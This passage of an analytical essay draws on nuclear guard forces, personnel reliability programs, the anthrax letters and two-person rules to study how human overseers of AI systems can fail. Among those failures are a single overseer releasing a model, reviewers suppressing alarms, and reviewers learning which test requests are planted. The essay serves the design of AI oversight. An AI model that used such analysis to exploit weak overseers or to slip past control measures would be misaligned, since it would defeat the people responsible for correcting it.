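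Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many sites have large guard forces, so people with experience evidently believe that guards are still useful after the first handful. This is fairly weak evidence because, as Sagan points out in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, leaders have to show after a disaster that they are doing something, and they might build large forces for that reason whether or not the extra guards helped.

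The table shows that effectiveness in the 0.85 model eventually collapses as the force grows. Bunn also wrote that it declines but never collapses. That is true on his chart, which stops at 15 guards, where the force is still 70% effective. The 0.95 version also collapses, though much later. Any fixed percentage loss for each added person will eventually outweigh the benefit of adding them. With hundreds of overseers, even a very small loss per colleague would make the group ineffective if it continued at the same rate.

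Adding guards to a large workforce probably doesn't make each guard much less diligent, since someone with 500 colleagues is unlikely to be much lazier than someone with 400. A large group's performance depends on its total effort, n × e, where n is the number of guards and e is each guard's average effectiveness. If e falls proportionally less than n grows, total effort rises. If doubling the staff halves everyone's effectiveness, total effort stays the same and the extra salaries are wasted.

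*Redundancy and Reliability*, which builds on Sagan's article, uses an economic model to explain how much people ease off. Watching carefully takes effort, and each person does less of it when others might catch the same problem. Whether a larger group is more reliable depends on how quickly the effort required for a little more vigilance falls as people relax. If it falls steeply, people relax only slightly before more vigilance is worth the effort again, and adding people helps. If it falls slowly, they relax so much that adding people makes the group less reliable.

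Nobody had published measurements that could show which curve was right for nuclear guards. Bunn proposed collecting them during the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser tag. He acknowledged that guards know when a test is happening, which would hide some shirking, and he wanted independent teams to design the tests. In January 2004, the US Energy Department's inspector general found that managers of the contractor guarding Y-12 had been telling guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target. Bunn and Sagan add that several participants said the defenders had disabled their sensors so that the system could never record them as shot. The contractor had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

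### What a larger force can do

Bunn had other reasons to think a larger force would protect a plant better. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They would be more likely to stay if there were enough of them to win. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule for critical tasks, which a small one may not have enough people to do.

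A traitor also does less damage in a larger force. Bunn imagines five guards facing three attackers. If one guard changes sides, the fight is four against four. With 20 guards, it is 19 against four. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning traitor in a given year, the larger force is about four times as likely to contain a traitor (2.0% instead of 0.5%). But nine of the 20 would have to change sides before the attackers outnumbered the defenders.

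He also thought "effectiveness" was a misleading measure because it depends on the size of the attack. If a force will never face more than three attackers and would almost certainly defeat three, adding guards helps little, but the same force might lose to ten. American regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the attack that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC raised it for nuclear power plants in 2003.

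Bunn was more worried than Sagan about what happens when a plant has to hire guards quickly. The plant may shorten background checks, accept weaker applicants and train them less. It may also make existing guards work longer hours, or hold down pay to cover the cost. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after the NRC ordered tighter security.

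When a plant adds guards, weaker background checks can raise the risk of an insider more than the increase in numbers does. Suppose a site has 100 guards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an insider in a given year. The chance of at least one insider that year is 1.0%. Adding 100 equally reliable guards raises it to 2.0%. If weaker checks mean that each new guard's chance is 1 in 1,000 instead, it rises to 10.4%, and the new guards account for ten-elevenths of the expected insiders.

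### A simulated guard force

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three objections in a computer simulation because real data were scarce. An earlier conference version gives the equations. The simulated site has eight guards and needs ten. Managers notice changes in security after a delay and hire guards to close the gap, up to the limit of their budget. When the model includes none of the problems Sagan raised, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

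When infiltrators are added, security improves at first, then falls as the force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators, and this cycle continues until they reach the budget limit. Shirking alone makes the force less efficient, but hiring still improves security. It does make the infiltration problem worse, because managers need more guards to do the same work. Overcompensation alone doesn't make hiring reduce security either, but it leads managers to take on more risky work whenever security seems good, which makes the site easier for infiltrators to harm.

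Ghaffarzadegan counts this as support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, infiltration and shirking. Only infiltration reduced security, however, and that result depends on severe assumptions. When the force is 20% larger than managers can properly supervise, each guard's chance of being an infiltrator jumps from 0.05% to 1%. A force of 12 would then have an average of 0.12 infiltrators, and the equations let even this fraction of one infiltrator more than double the attackers' strength. Under these assumptions, it is unsurprising that adding guards made the plant less secure.

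The result for shirking also depends on the model's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many guards there are. Under that assumption, enough hiring will always overcome shirking, but smaller increases may not. In the model, 12 guards do the work of 8.4 fully attentive ones, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten.

The simulation's more useful finding is that security stayed close to the desired level when managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the guard force. This remedy is also a sensible answer to Bunn's worry about hurried hiring, though it means each new guard costs more than the salary alone.

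### When guards are the insiders

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, had more protection than usual when two of her bodyguards killed her. In June 1984 she had sent troops into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove Sikh separatists. Death threats followed, and extra security personnel arrived at her residence. According to Bunn and Sagan, the officer in charge of her personal security later said the reorganisation of her security aimed "to prevent an attack from the outside". Other officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed members of one community from her house.

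On October 31, 1984, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, both Sikhs, shot Indira Gandhi as she walked to an interview. Beant Singh was a personal favourite who had guarded her for almost a decade. Satwant Singh was 21 and had been with her security detail for just ten months, according to Magzter. The authorities suspended the two senior police officers responsible for her security, as NZPA-NYT's *Guard would have killed Rajiv, too* reported at the time.

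Adding guards put Satwant Singh beside Indira Gandhi, but he had joined months before the raid on the Golden Temple, so he was not one of the reinforcements that followed it. Beant Singh fired first and hit her three times before Satwant, his younger colleague, fired. The stronger lesson is that the extra guards could not help once a man within arm's reach had decided to shoot. Beant Singh's long service did not protect her, just as it did not protect Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, that his principal guard had spent seven years with the family before killing him in 2011.

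The raid was also a common cause, since it gave both men a grievance at the same time. Moving every Sikh guard to the perimeter would probably have prevented this attack. But religion is a very poor predictor of who will become an assassin. Disloyal guards are so rare that, as with people who fail a polygraph, almost all of those moved would probably have been loyal.

Thefts provide a larger set of cases. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The database comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose report *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) covers 62 crimes by employees of banks, museums, armoured-car companies and other organisations. Guards can often reach both the valuables and the alarms. One guard at an electronics warehouse invited a crime ring to steal $2.7 million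 worth of microchips during his shift.

The 41% can't show that guards are less honest than other employees without knowing what share of the staff they made up, and at an armoured-car company it may be most of them. Hoffman and colleagues chose the cases for their resemblance to possible nuclear crimes and call the sample purely descriptive. None of the organisations had security comparable to a nuclear site's. The sample may also understate the share of guards, because 13 cases were lost when organisations refused to cooperate, and most of the refusals came from armoured-car companies and banks.

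The cases support Bunn's argument for using extra staff to work in pairs. In eight of the 62 crimes, the theft succeeded partly because one person had sole responsibility for the valuables. But posting several guards together is not enough if one can get the others to leave. In Chicago, an armoured-car company's guard persuaded the two colleagues on duty with him to leave before his accomplices arrived and stole $4.3 million.

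At least two insiders took part in 20 of the 62 crimes. Most of the insiders who conspired already worked together, so collusion looks easier than it would be if they had to recruit strangers. In most of those cases the thieves didn't need a partner to reach the goods, and Hoffman and colleagues think having one mainly gave them courage.

### From guards to overseers

Bunn's argument about outnumbering a traitor does not apply to overseers with enough access to release an AI system alone. Guards fight an attack together, so the loyal ones can make up for a disloyal one. An overseer acting alone doesn't have to defeat anybody. Nineteen loyal colleagues help only if they notice in time and can reverse the release, and they can't reverse it once a stolen copy of the model is on someone else's computers.

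Shirking makes this worse. Overseers with more colleagues may be less vigilant and approve things carelessly more often, because each can trust that somebody else has checked. There is no reason to expect that having more colleagues makes anyone harder to bribe or persuade.

Suppose a company expands from five overseers to ten, and any of them can either stop an AI system or release it. With Bunn's mild 0.95 multiplier, the chance that all of them miss a dangerous action falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. If the system attempts one such action every ten years on average, the yearly risk of a missed action falls by about 0.07 percentage points. But if each overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a compliant operator in a given year, the yearly risk of a release rises from 0.5% to 1.0%. This increase is about seven times the reduction in the risk of a missed action. If the system attempted a dangerous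 action every year, the reduction would be slightly larger than the increase.

The company can keep most of the benefit by giving the five newcomers the power to stop the system but not to release it. It would still have to prevent any of them from dismissing an alarm alone, since suppressing a warning can be as harmful as approving a bad request. Bunn's argument for a two-person rule therefore applies well here, provided that the new staff co-sign existing decisions and can't approve requests on their own.

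His worry about hurried hiring also applies to AI overseers. A company that suddenly needs hundreds of reviewers, perhaps because a new rule requires human oversight, has the same reasons to rush vetting as a power plant did after 2001, and contractors can supply people faster than anyone can vet them. Bunn's proposal to measure performance is easier to follow with overseers than with guards, because it doesn't require a mock raid. A company can mix into the ordinary workload, unannounced, harmless test requests that reviewers should refuse, and compare how often large and small teams catch them.

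## Reliability programs for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Test requests can show how carefully reviewers work now, but not whether they will still be reliable next year. For decades, the US armed forces have been trying to judge whether people who handle nuclear weapons will stay reliable. Their personnel reliability program screens people before they take a sensitive post, keeps evaluating them while they hold it, and removes those judged unreliable. Commanders have removed tens of thousands of people this way, so these removals provide far more data than the 209 spies in Herbig's database.

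### How a person gets certified

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets out the rules of the military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The rules apply to service members, civilian employees and contractors, and divide their posts into two classes. Critical posts include those that combine access to a weapon with the technical knowledge to misuse it undetected, and those that involve launch codes. Bomber pilots and missile crews hold critical posts. Controlled posts involve either access without that knowledge, as with crane operators, or guarding the weapons. Both classes require certification, which a cook in the same unit does not need.

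Visitors don't count as having access while watched by a certified person who could recognise an unauthorised act. The manual also tells officials to keep certified posts to the minimum the mission requires and to review the number every year. This limits N, the number of people who could do harm, before anyone tries to improve p.

Candidates for critical posts must be eligible for a top-secret clearance, and those for controlled posts must be eligible for a secret clearance. Investigators should normally have completed the background check within the past five years. A doctor or a trained medical reviewer examines the candidate's health records. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates also take drug tests and must show they can do the job competently. Some people who work on nuclear command and control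 face random polygraph tests.

The certifying official then makes an "overall common sense judgment", guided by the manual's lists of warning signs, such as unpaid debts or a pattern of dishonesty, and of circumstances that might excuse them. Certifying officials hold certified posts themselves, so a more senior reviewing official has to screen them first.

If a post must be filled before the background check is finished, the certifying official can grant interim certification. Entry lists and badges must show that the certification is interim, and two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team. Multiplying their individual failure rates could underestimate the chance that both fail, because neither has a finished background check and the missing information could be hiding a problem in both.

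The commander who decides whether people are fit also needs enough people to do the work. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, warns that a commander who enforces drug rules strictly may lose staff the unit needs, and that short-staffed commanders have sometimes assigned mentally unstable people to short-term duties. A force-wide shortage would push many commanders towards leniency at once.

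### Evaluation, suspension and return

Certified people must report anything about themselves or their certified colleagues that could affect reliability. They also agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. They undergo a new background investigation every five years, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel.

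Doctors advise the certifying official when an illness, a medicine or short-term stress might impair someone's work. They don't always have to give the reason. If a certified person has confidentially reported being sexually assaulted, the doctor can recommend a suspension without mentioning the assault.

Suspension takes people off nuclear duties without starting the process of removing them from the program. It can last up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. Any suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a mental health assessment, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension. An employer of AI overseers could usefully copy the use of suspension, because colleagues who fear an overreaction, as Teixeira's did, may find it easier to report a worry if the usual result is a few weeks on other work.

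Decertification is the removal of a person's approval to hold a certified post. The certifying official must give the reasons in writing within 15 working days, and the reviewing official then has another 15 to decide. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record. Some findings require decertification, including drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks.

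People can return if the reason for their removal no longer exists. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder must complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, then pass a psychological evaluation. The head of the military department or agency must approve the return, and screening starts over.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the weapons, has a separate Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712). It has a similar structure but more fixed checks. Each person needs a new certification every year, based on separate reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, a manager and security officials. Random drug and alcohol tests take place at least once every 12 months, and the psychological evaluation includes written tests and an interview.

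In 1991 Abrams wanted the military to give every candidate a physician's examination and a standard psychological test. The current military manual still relies mainly on health records and requires a medical evaluation only if those records are inadequate. Neither approach is obviously better at finding insiders, because a written test for a rare trait also flags many loyal people, as the polygraph does.

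### Sixty-six thousand decertifications

Abrams collected the Defense Department's yearly totals for 1975 to 1990.

| Year | Decertified | People in the program | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3% |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3% |
| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2% |
| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0% |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8% |
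| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2% |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6% |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8% |
| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9% |

There were 66,133 decertifications in total, or about 4% of the people in the program each year. The rate averaged 4.5% over the first ten years. If the risk stayed at that level every year, about one person in five would lose certification during a five-year posting. An AI company with 100 overseers and similar standards would have to replace three to five of them a year, on top of ordinary turnover. If it had no vetted replacements ready, its managers would have the same reason to be lenient as a commander who is short of staff.

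These rates are not values of p, because most of the people removed had done nothing to harm the organisation deliberately, and many might never have done so. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the decertifications, mental, physical or character traits for 20%, courts martial, convictions and contempt for the law for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol abuse for about 10%, and negligence for 8%. Spying, theft and sabotage have no category of their own, though a court martial could have been for any of them. At one known spy per million cleared people a year, this workforce would have produced one or two known spies over the whole 16 years. Even if there were two and the program caught both, it would have decertified more than 30,000 people for each spy.

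A large number of removals can mean that supervisors notice trouble and act on it. It can also mean that screening keeps letting unreliable people in. Abrams takes the gloomier view, and infers from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. But 1,900 is the number removed in a year, and the number still in their posts depends on how long it takes to find them:

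people awaiting detection = removals per year × average years before removal

This holds if the numbers are steady from year to year. If supervisors took a month on average to remove someone who had become unreliable, about 160 such people would be working at any time. If they took three years, there would be 5,700. Abrams's 1,900 is right only if the average is one year. Unreliable people who are never detected would add to all of these figures, and decertification records can't show how many there are.

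The yearly totals also don't show how long after certification people were removed. Many early removals would suggest that screening had missed existing problems, while later removals would suggest that people had changed since certification, which no initial screening could prevent.

Abrams attributes most of the fall in the rate after 1983 to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and found no evidence that monitoring had become lax. In a 1980 survey, 27% of military respondents had used drugs in the past 30 days. By 1985 the figure was about 14% among those aged 18 to 25, the age group that used drugs most. Decertifications for drug abuse fell, while those for alcohol rose.

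The share of people in the program who were decertified for psychiatric or behavioural problems fell from about 1.0% in 1975 to 0.8% in 1990. These problems grew from about 24% to 27% of all decertifications, but total decertifications fell faster than enrolment.

Between 1975 and 1990, the number of people decertified each year fell by 63%. The decertification rate fell by a third and enrolment fell by 44%, so the drop came more from having fewer people in sensitive posts than from having more reliable ones. Abrams attributes the smaller workforce mainly to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and automated security systems that replaced some guards.

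Official figures show about 7,000 decertifications from 1990 to 1996. Of these, 1,900 were in 1990, which leaves about 850 a year from 1991 to 1996. If the annual decertification rate stayed near 3%, the program averaged about 28,000 people in those six years. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that it had 10,603 at the end of 2016. Part of that drop occurred because the Air Force had moved its guards into a separate program with 36,464 people, many of them at bases without nuclear weapons.

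That move also provided a rare check on earlier decisions. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards who had previously failed to qualify for the PRP or lost their certification, and found 2,628 of them (83%) eligible. Some had recovered from medical problems, and others had been disqualified under rules that no longer applied, including one about the effects of hypnosis on job performance. The 83% doesn't show that the original decisions were wrong, since many may have been right at the time. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, and anyone who failed the review had to retrain for another job or leave, so reviewers had reasons to be lenient.

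### Four violent cases at one submarine base

The decertification figures leave out people whom the program should have removed but didn't. Abrams describes four cases linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and 1,024 certified people. In January 1989 a young Marine killed himself on guard duty. That July a technician from a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple. In August police arrested a reserve commander who had stabbed two people to death. In January 1990 another submarine technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself. A lawyer for the last man's family disputed the official account and said he was murdered too.

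All four had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing that might have led to removal. None of the crimes involved a nuclear weapon. Abrams chose the base because the cases there came very close together, so they can't be used to estimate how often certified people become violent.

In two of the cases, other people had seen warning signs. The Marine had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Reporting this behaviour would have led to his decertification. The second technician was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and say he was a trained assassin, but his superiors did not hear about it. Nothing suggests that the four acts of violence had a common cause, but the failure to report probably did, at least within each unit, because the same workplace habits and fears affect everyone who might speak up.

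### Cheating at Malmstrom and LSD at F.E. Warren

In 2013, Air Force investigators looking into suspected drug use found test material on the phones of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, an intercontinental missile base in Montana. Officers there took monthly tests of their knowledge of nuclear procedures and needed 90% to pass, according to Raatz (2014), in *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. The cheating inquiry implicated about half of the base's launch officers, according to Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*. The final count was 100 officers, although the allegations against nine were unsubstantiated, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*.

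Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* describes what 79 officers did in a test-cheating case. Of these, 32 sent answers, and 28 of them also received answers. Another 39 received answers or other test information without sending any, and three asked for it but got nothing. Five knew about the cheating and didn't report it. Four officers led the ring, and three of them were also under investigation for drug use.

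Having more people who knew about the cheating did not make a report much more likely, because most of those people were taking part. Most of the 79 would have had to incriminate themselves, and all would have had to report friends, so their silence was not independent. If each had independently had a 5% chance of reporting the cheating, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than 2%.

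The officers also shared a motive for cheating. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders used the test scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100% even though 90% was a pass. The Air Force relieved nine officers of their posts, let the base's senior commander retire and said it would discipline 91 others, according to *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal* (2014). CBS News' *Air Force fires 9 commanders in nuke missile cheating scandal* reports that none of the nine took part directly and lists low morale and weak management among the root causes.

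Certifying officials have to judge whether people are technically competent, and cheating had made these test scores poor evidence of that. Cheating on a test is still very different from sabotage, and an officer who copied an answer might refuse an unlawful order. An AI company that ranked reviewers by their results on planted test requests could create the same incentive to cheat, especially if reviewers could warn each other which requests were tests.

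The Associated Press reported in 2018, from court-martial records, that airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had bought, used and distributed LSD. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, and courts martial convicted six of using or distributing the drug. None of the airmen was accused of using drugs on duty. Investigators learned of the drug ring in 2016, after one member posted about drug use on social media.

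The airmen supplied each other, so one person's drug use made another's more likely. The Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in 2006 because it found so few users. That was a reasonable way to save money while users were rare and scattered, but it meant that routine tests would miss every member of the ring, no matter how often each airman was tested.

### What the 2014 reviews changed

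In 2014, after a series of incidents, the defense secretary ordered an internal and an independent review of the nuclear forces. The independent team visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites. Its report to the Department of Defense (2014) calls the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) "a burdensome, largely administrative exercise" and criticises a wider culture in which passing inspections had become the mission. Members of the nuclear forces complained about the program more often than about any other obstacle to their work.

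According to GAO, inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files to check whether commanders and doctors had made the right decisions. They could fault a unit for certifying someone after a routine eye examination, even if that person had worked without any problem. They also cited minor errors, such as forms filled out in the wrong colour of ink. One person's mistake could lead to an unsatisfactory rating for an entire submarine or air wing. Some units responded by suspending people for every medical appointment off the base.

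These inspections gave many units the same incentive to protect themselves with paperwork. They could also discourage honesty, since the whole unit might lose its rating if one person reported a small problem. A company that punished a team of AI overseers for every reported mistake would probably receive fewer reports.

The Defense Department reduced the program to nine essential requirements and abolished a rule that required commanders to decertify people temporarily as soon as they received information that might justify removal. The Air Force set up a central office to check the files of people moving into certified posts, because commanders outside the nuclear forces had often applied the standards too strictly or too loosely. Inspections were held every 24 months instead of every 18, and inspectors began to rely more on interviews and discussions of hypothetical cases than on files.

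Air Force officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that people now felt more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is only those officials' impression after one inspection. In 2017 the Air Force had not yet measured how well its new standards for guards worked. Checking fewer files also makes it easier to miss a commander who is keeping someone unreliable, because an outside inspector is one of the few people who might notice. The Navy kept some protection against this by continuing to inspect a sample of health records.

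### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens face the same problems, since one person there may have enough access to carry out an attack. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. The letters killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

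Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, says nobody has established Ivins's motive. He may have wanted to restore his standing at work, impress colleagues or draw attention to the threat of biological attack. He also stood to gain financially as part-owner of a vaccine patent. Separately, he committed several safety violations, probably because of declining mental and physical health, and eventually lost access to the anthrax laboratory.

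Several people knew before the attacks that he was seriously unwell. The Justice Department's 2010 case summary quotes emails from 2000 in which he told a former colleague about paranoid thoughts. That year he also told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. A panel of behavioural experts, including Schouten, studied his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret clearance if the Army had known about it. According to the panel, the Army could have obtained the records that contained this information.

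The warning signs were spread among people who each knew only some of them, as with the two FBI task force offices that knew of Nidal Hasan's messages. Counsellors also had a duty of confidentiality, and weakening it could stop other scientists from seeking treatment. The panel also had the advantage of hindsight, because it was studying a man the FBI had already accused. The same symptoms would have looked less alarming in one scientist among thousands. After the attacks, the Army created a reliability program for its biological laboratories, and Ivins continued to work with anthrax under it.

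The case against Ivins never went to trial, and the scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators found genetic variants in the mailed spores that matched those in a flask in his care. The National Research Council reviewed this work in 2011 and found that it supported a link to the flask but could not, on its own, establish where the spores came from. Other people also had access to the flask, so even a certain match would not have identified the sender.

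If Ivins was innocent, his history isn't evidence that psychiatric screening would have prevented the attacks, because the sender might have had no such history. It would still be true that Ivins kept access to anthrax for years while seriously ill, but many people with mental illness never hurt anyone.

### The 2009 advice against a national laboratory program

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government considered a national reliability program for everyone working with select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regards as most dangerous. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board's report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), advised against creating the program.

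The board found too little evidence that such programs identify insider threats, and so could not justify the burden on laboratories. It worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists away from research on vaccines and treatments, which would also make the country less safe. The FBI already checked everyone with access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The board preferred to strengthen those checks and to encourage laboratories to build a culture in which staff take responsibility for each other's conduct.

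Some rough numbers help explain the board's reluctance. Suppose 10,000 people have access to select agents and one of them carries out an attack in a given decade. A national program that removed 3% of the people it covered each year, as the PRP did in the late 1980s, would remove about 3,000 people in that decade and might still miss the attacker. Many of the 3,000 would be specialists whom a laboratory could not quickly replace.

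The case for a national program depends on how much harm one person could do. Removing 3,000 scientists to prevent five deaths would be hard to defend, but an attack with a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than the anthrax letters did. The lack of evidence is partly unavoidable, because attacks are so rare that even a program that prevented half of them might show no measurable effect for decades. The nuclear program has never had to show such an effect. Other countries' practices don't settle the matter either. In 1991, according to Abrams, France gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain had no special screening for them, but Abrams does not show that either approach produced more reliable people.

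The board's alternative, a culture of responsibility, also had a weakness because it depends on colleagues reporting each other. Schouten describes a survey by Bell and colleagues that asked staff at a large energy organisation what would make them act on worrying behaviour. Staff said they would be less likely to act if the person was senior to them, if they doubted that a report would stay confidential, or if the procedure was unclear. The main obstacles were uncertainty about how to interpret what they had seen and how to respond. The survey measured intentions, and people may be even less willing to report a real colleague. Ivins was a senior scientist, and the FBI's record checks did not cover his outpatient treatment.

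The government eventually chose a compromise. In 2012 it designated the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, and required laboratories that hold them to assess people before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each laboratory designs its own procedure and, like a commander who is short of staff, may have to decide whether to remove someone whose work it depends on.

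## The two-person rule in weapons, secret codes and a bank vault

Reliability programs try to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive posts, and the two-person rule limits the harm they can do if they get in. The US Air Force (2020) calls it the two-person concept. Its nuclear safety instruction designates places around weapons and critical components as no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone with a chance to do something wrong.

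The two people in the zone must both be certified under the personnel reliability program and have the commander's authorisation. Each must also know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong step promptly. Even an honest guard can't form a team with a warhead technician without having learned how technicians service a warhead. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act immediately to stop it, and military personnel who ignore these requirements break military law.

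The instruction counts it as a violation if someone alone in a no-lone zone could have tampered with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. Colleagues who find out must report it. This is stricter than waiting for evidence of tampering, which a skilled insider would try not to leave. A person may still use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the team's sight, if it offers no way to reach the weapon. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon can justify breaking the rule, but a war exercise can't.

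### Launch crews

In some places the equipment itself enforces the rule. American missile silos have two launch keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons need two different codes entered at about the same time, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The two officers in a Minuteman launch centre can't normally launch a missile by themselves, because a second crew in another centre has to turn its keys too. An officer who was deranged, bribed or deceived by a false order would therefore need three others to go along, two of them in the other centre.

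Requiring more people to agree also makes a lawful order more likely to fail. Schouten describes an "always-never" posture, in which nuclear forces are always ready to obey a legal authority and their weapons are never available to anyone else. If four officers must carry out a valid order and each has a 1% chance of being unable or unwilling to act, it fails about 4% of the time unless other crews can replace them. Russia reportedly has a three-person rule for guarding its nuclear weapons, which makes collusion harder but requires an extra guard on every shift.

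People who oversee AI face less of this conflict, because stopping a system is usually the safe choice. A company can require several people to approve a system's release while letting any one of them stop the system.

### Why a second signature is weaker

A second signature shows that somebody agreed to an act, but not that this person watched, understood what was happening or could have prevented it. The US Defense Department used to require two witnesses to sign a certificate when staff destroyed top-secret documents. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, the 1985 report of a commission that reviewed the department's security, found that many of the department's organisations neither followed nor enforced this requirement. Even in organisations that complied, a witness could have signed an hour later for papers he never saw destroyed.

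The Air Force's rule is harder to satisfy as a mere formality, because the second person must be present and understand the task. Whether the second person meets those conditions also determines how much two-party controls on AI models protect a company, and how much the two-person check in the EU AI Act protects the public.

### Cipher keys before and after John Walker

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who sold cipher material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. The material included keys, the secret settings a cipher machine uses to scramble and unscramble messages. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 along with his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, another former Navy communications specialist, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that Walker had given Moscow access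 to weapons and sensor data, naval tactics and information on the readiness of American forces, USNI News (2014) reports.

*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, an army major, who asked why the Navy's system had been so defenceless against one sailor acting alone. *The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox and colleagues, 1992), a paper by four officers at a Marine Corps school, gives part of the answer. Before the Walker case, the rules allowed one person to have access to keys without a partner, so there was no two-person rule for keys that Walker had to evade or that his colleagues could have neglected.

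The department did drop another safeguard during his career. Until 1975, it required formal authorisation for everyone with access to cipher material, and those people signed statements acknowledging their special responsibilities. It ended the program, which covered hundreds of thousands of employees, because the paperwork seemed to outweigh the small benefits. The 1985 commission unanimously favoured bringing back a narrower version. But the original had not stopped Walker, who sold keys for years while it was in force.

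The Navy first responded to the arrests by reducing the number of people with access to classified material and starting random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. It then introduced what it called two-person integrity. Two people had to sign for keys on delivery and destroy them together after use. In between, the keys had to be behind two locks or under the constant watch of two people with suitable clearances. Two people also had to be present whenever someone loaded keys into equipment by hand.

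A rule like this is particularly useful against a spy who has to keep stealing. If a partner has a 1% chance of noticing each theft, and the chances are independent, the partner has a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 100 thefts. Walker spied for at least nine years while in the Navy without a colleague exposing him. The ring was discovered because his ex-wife reported him to the FBI, according to a passage from Heath's thesis quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2005). A partner with a 1% chance of noticing would be nearly useless against someone who needs to act only once, for instance to release an AI system.

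The new rule would also have failed if the Navy had paired Walker with Whitworth. All three of Walker's accomplices were relatives or friends whom he had reason to trust before he involved them in a crime. An organisation that lets friends work as partners makes this kind of collusion easier.

### Unlocked server racks at the National Security Agency

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. He then leaked information about its surveillance programs to the press. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule. It was broadly meant to keep anyone from accessing sensitive information without another employee's approval, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security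 Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

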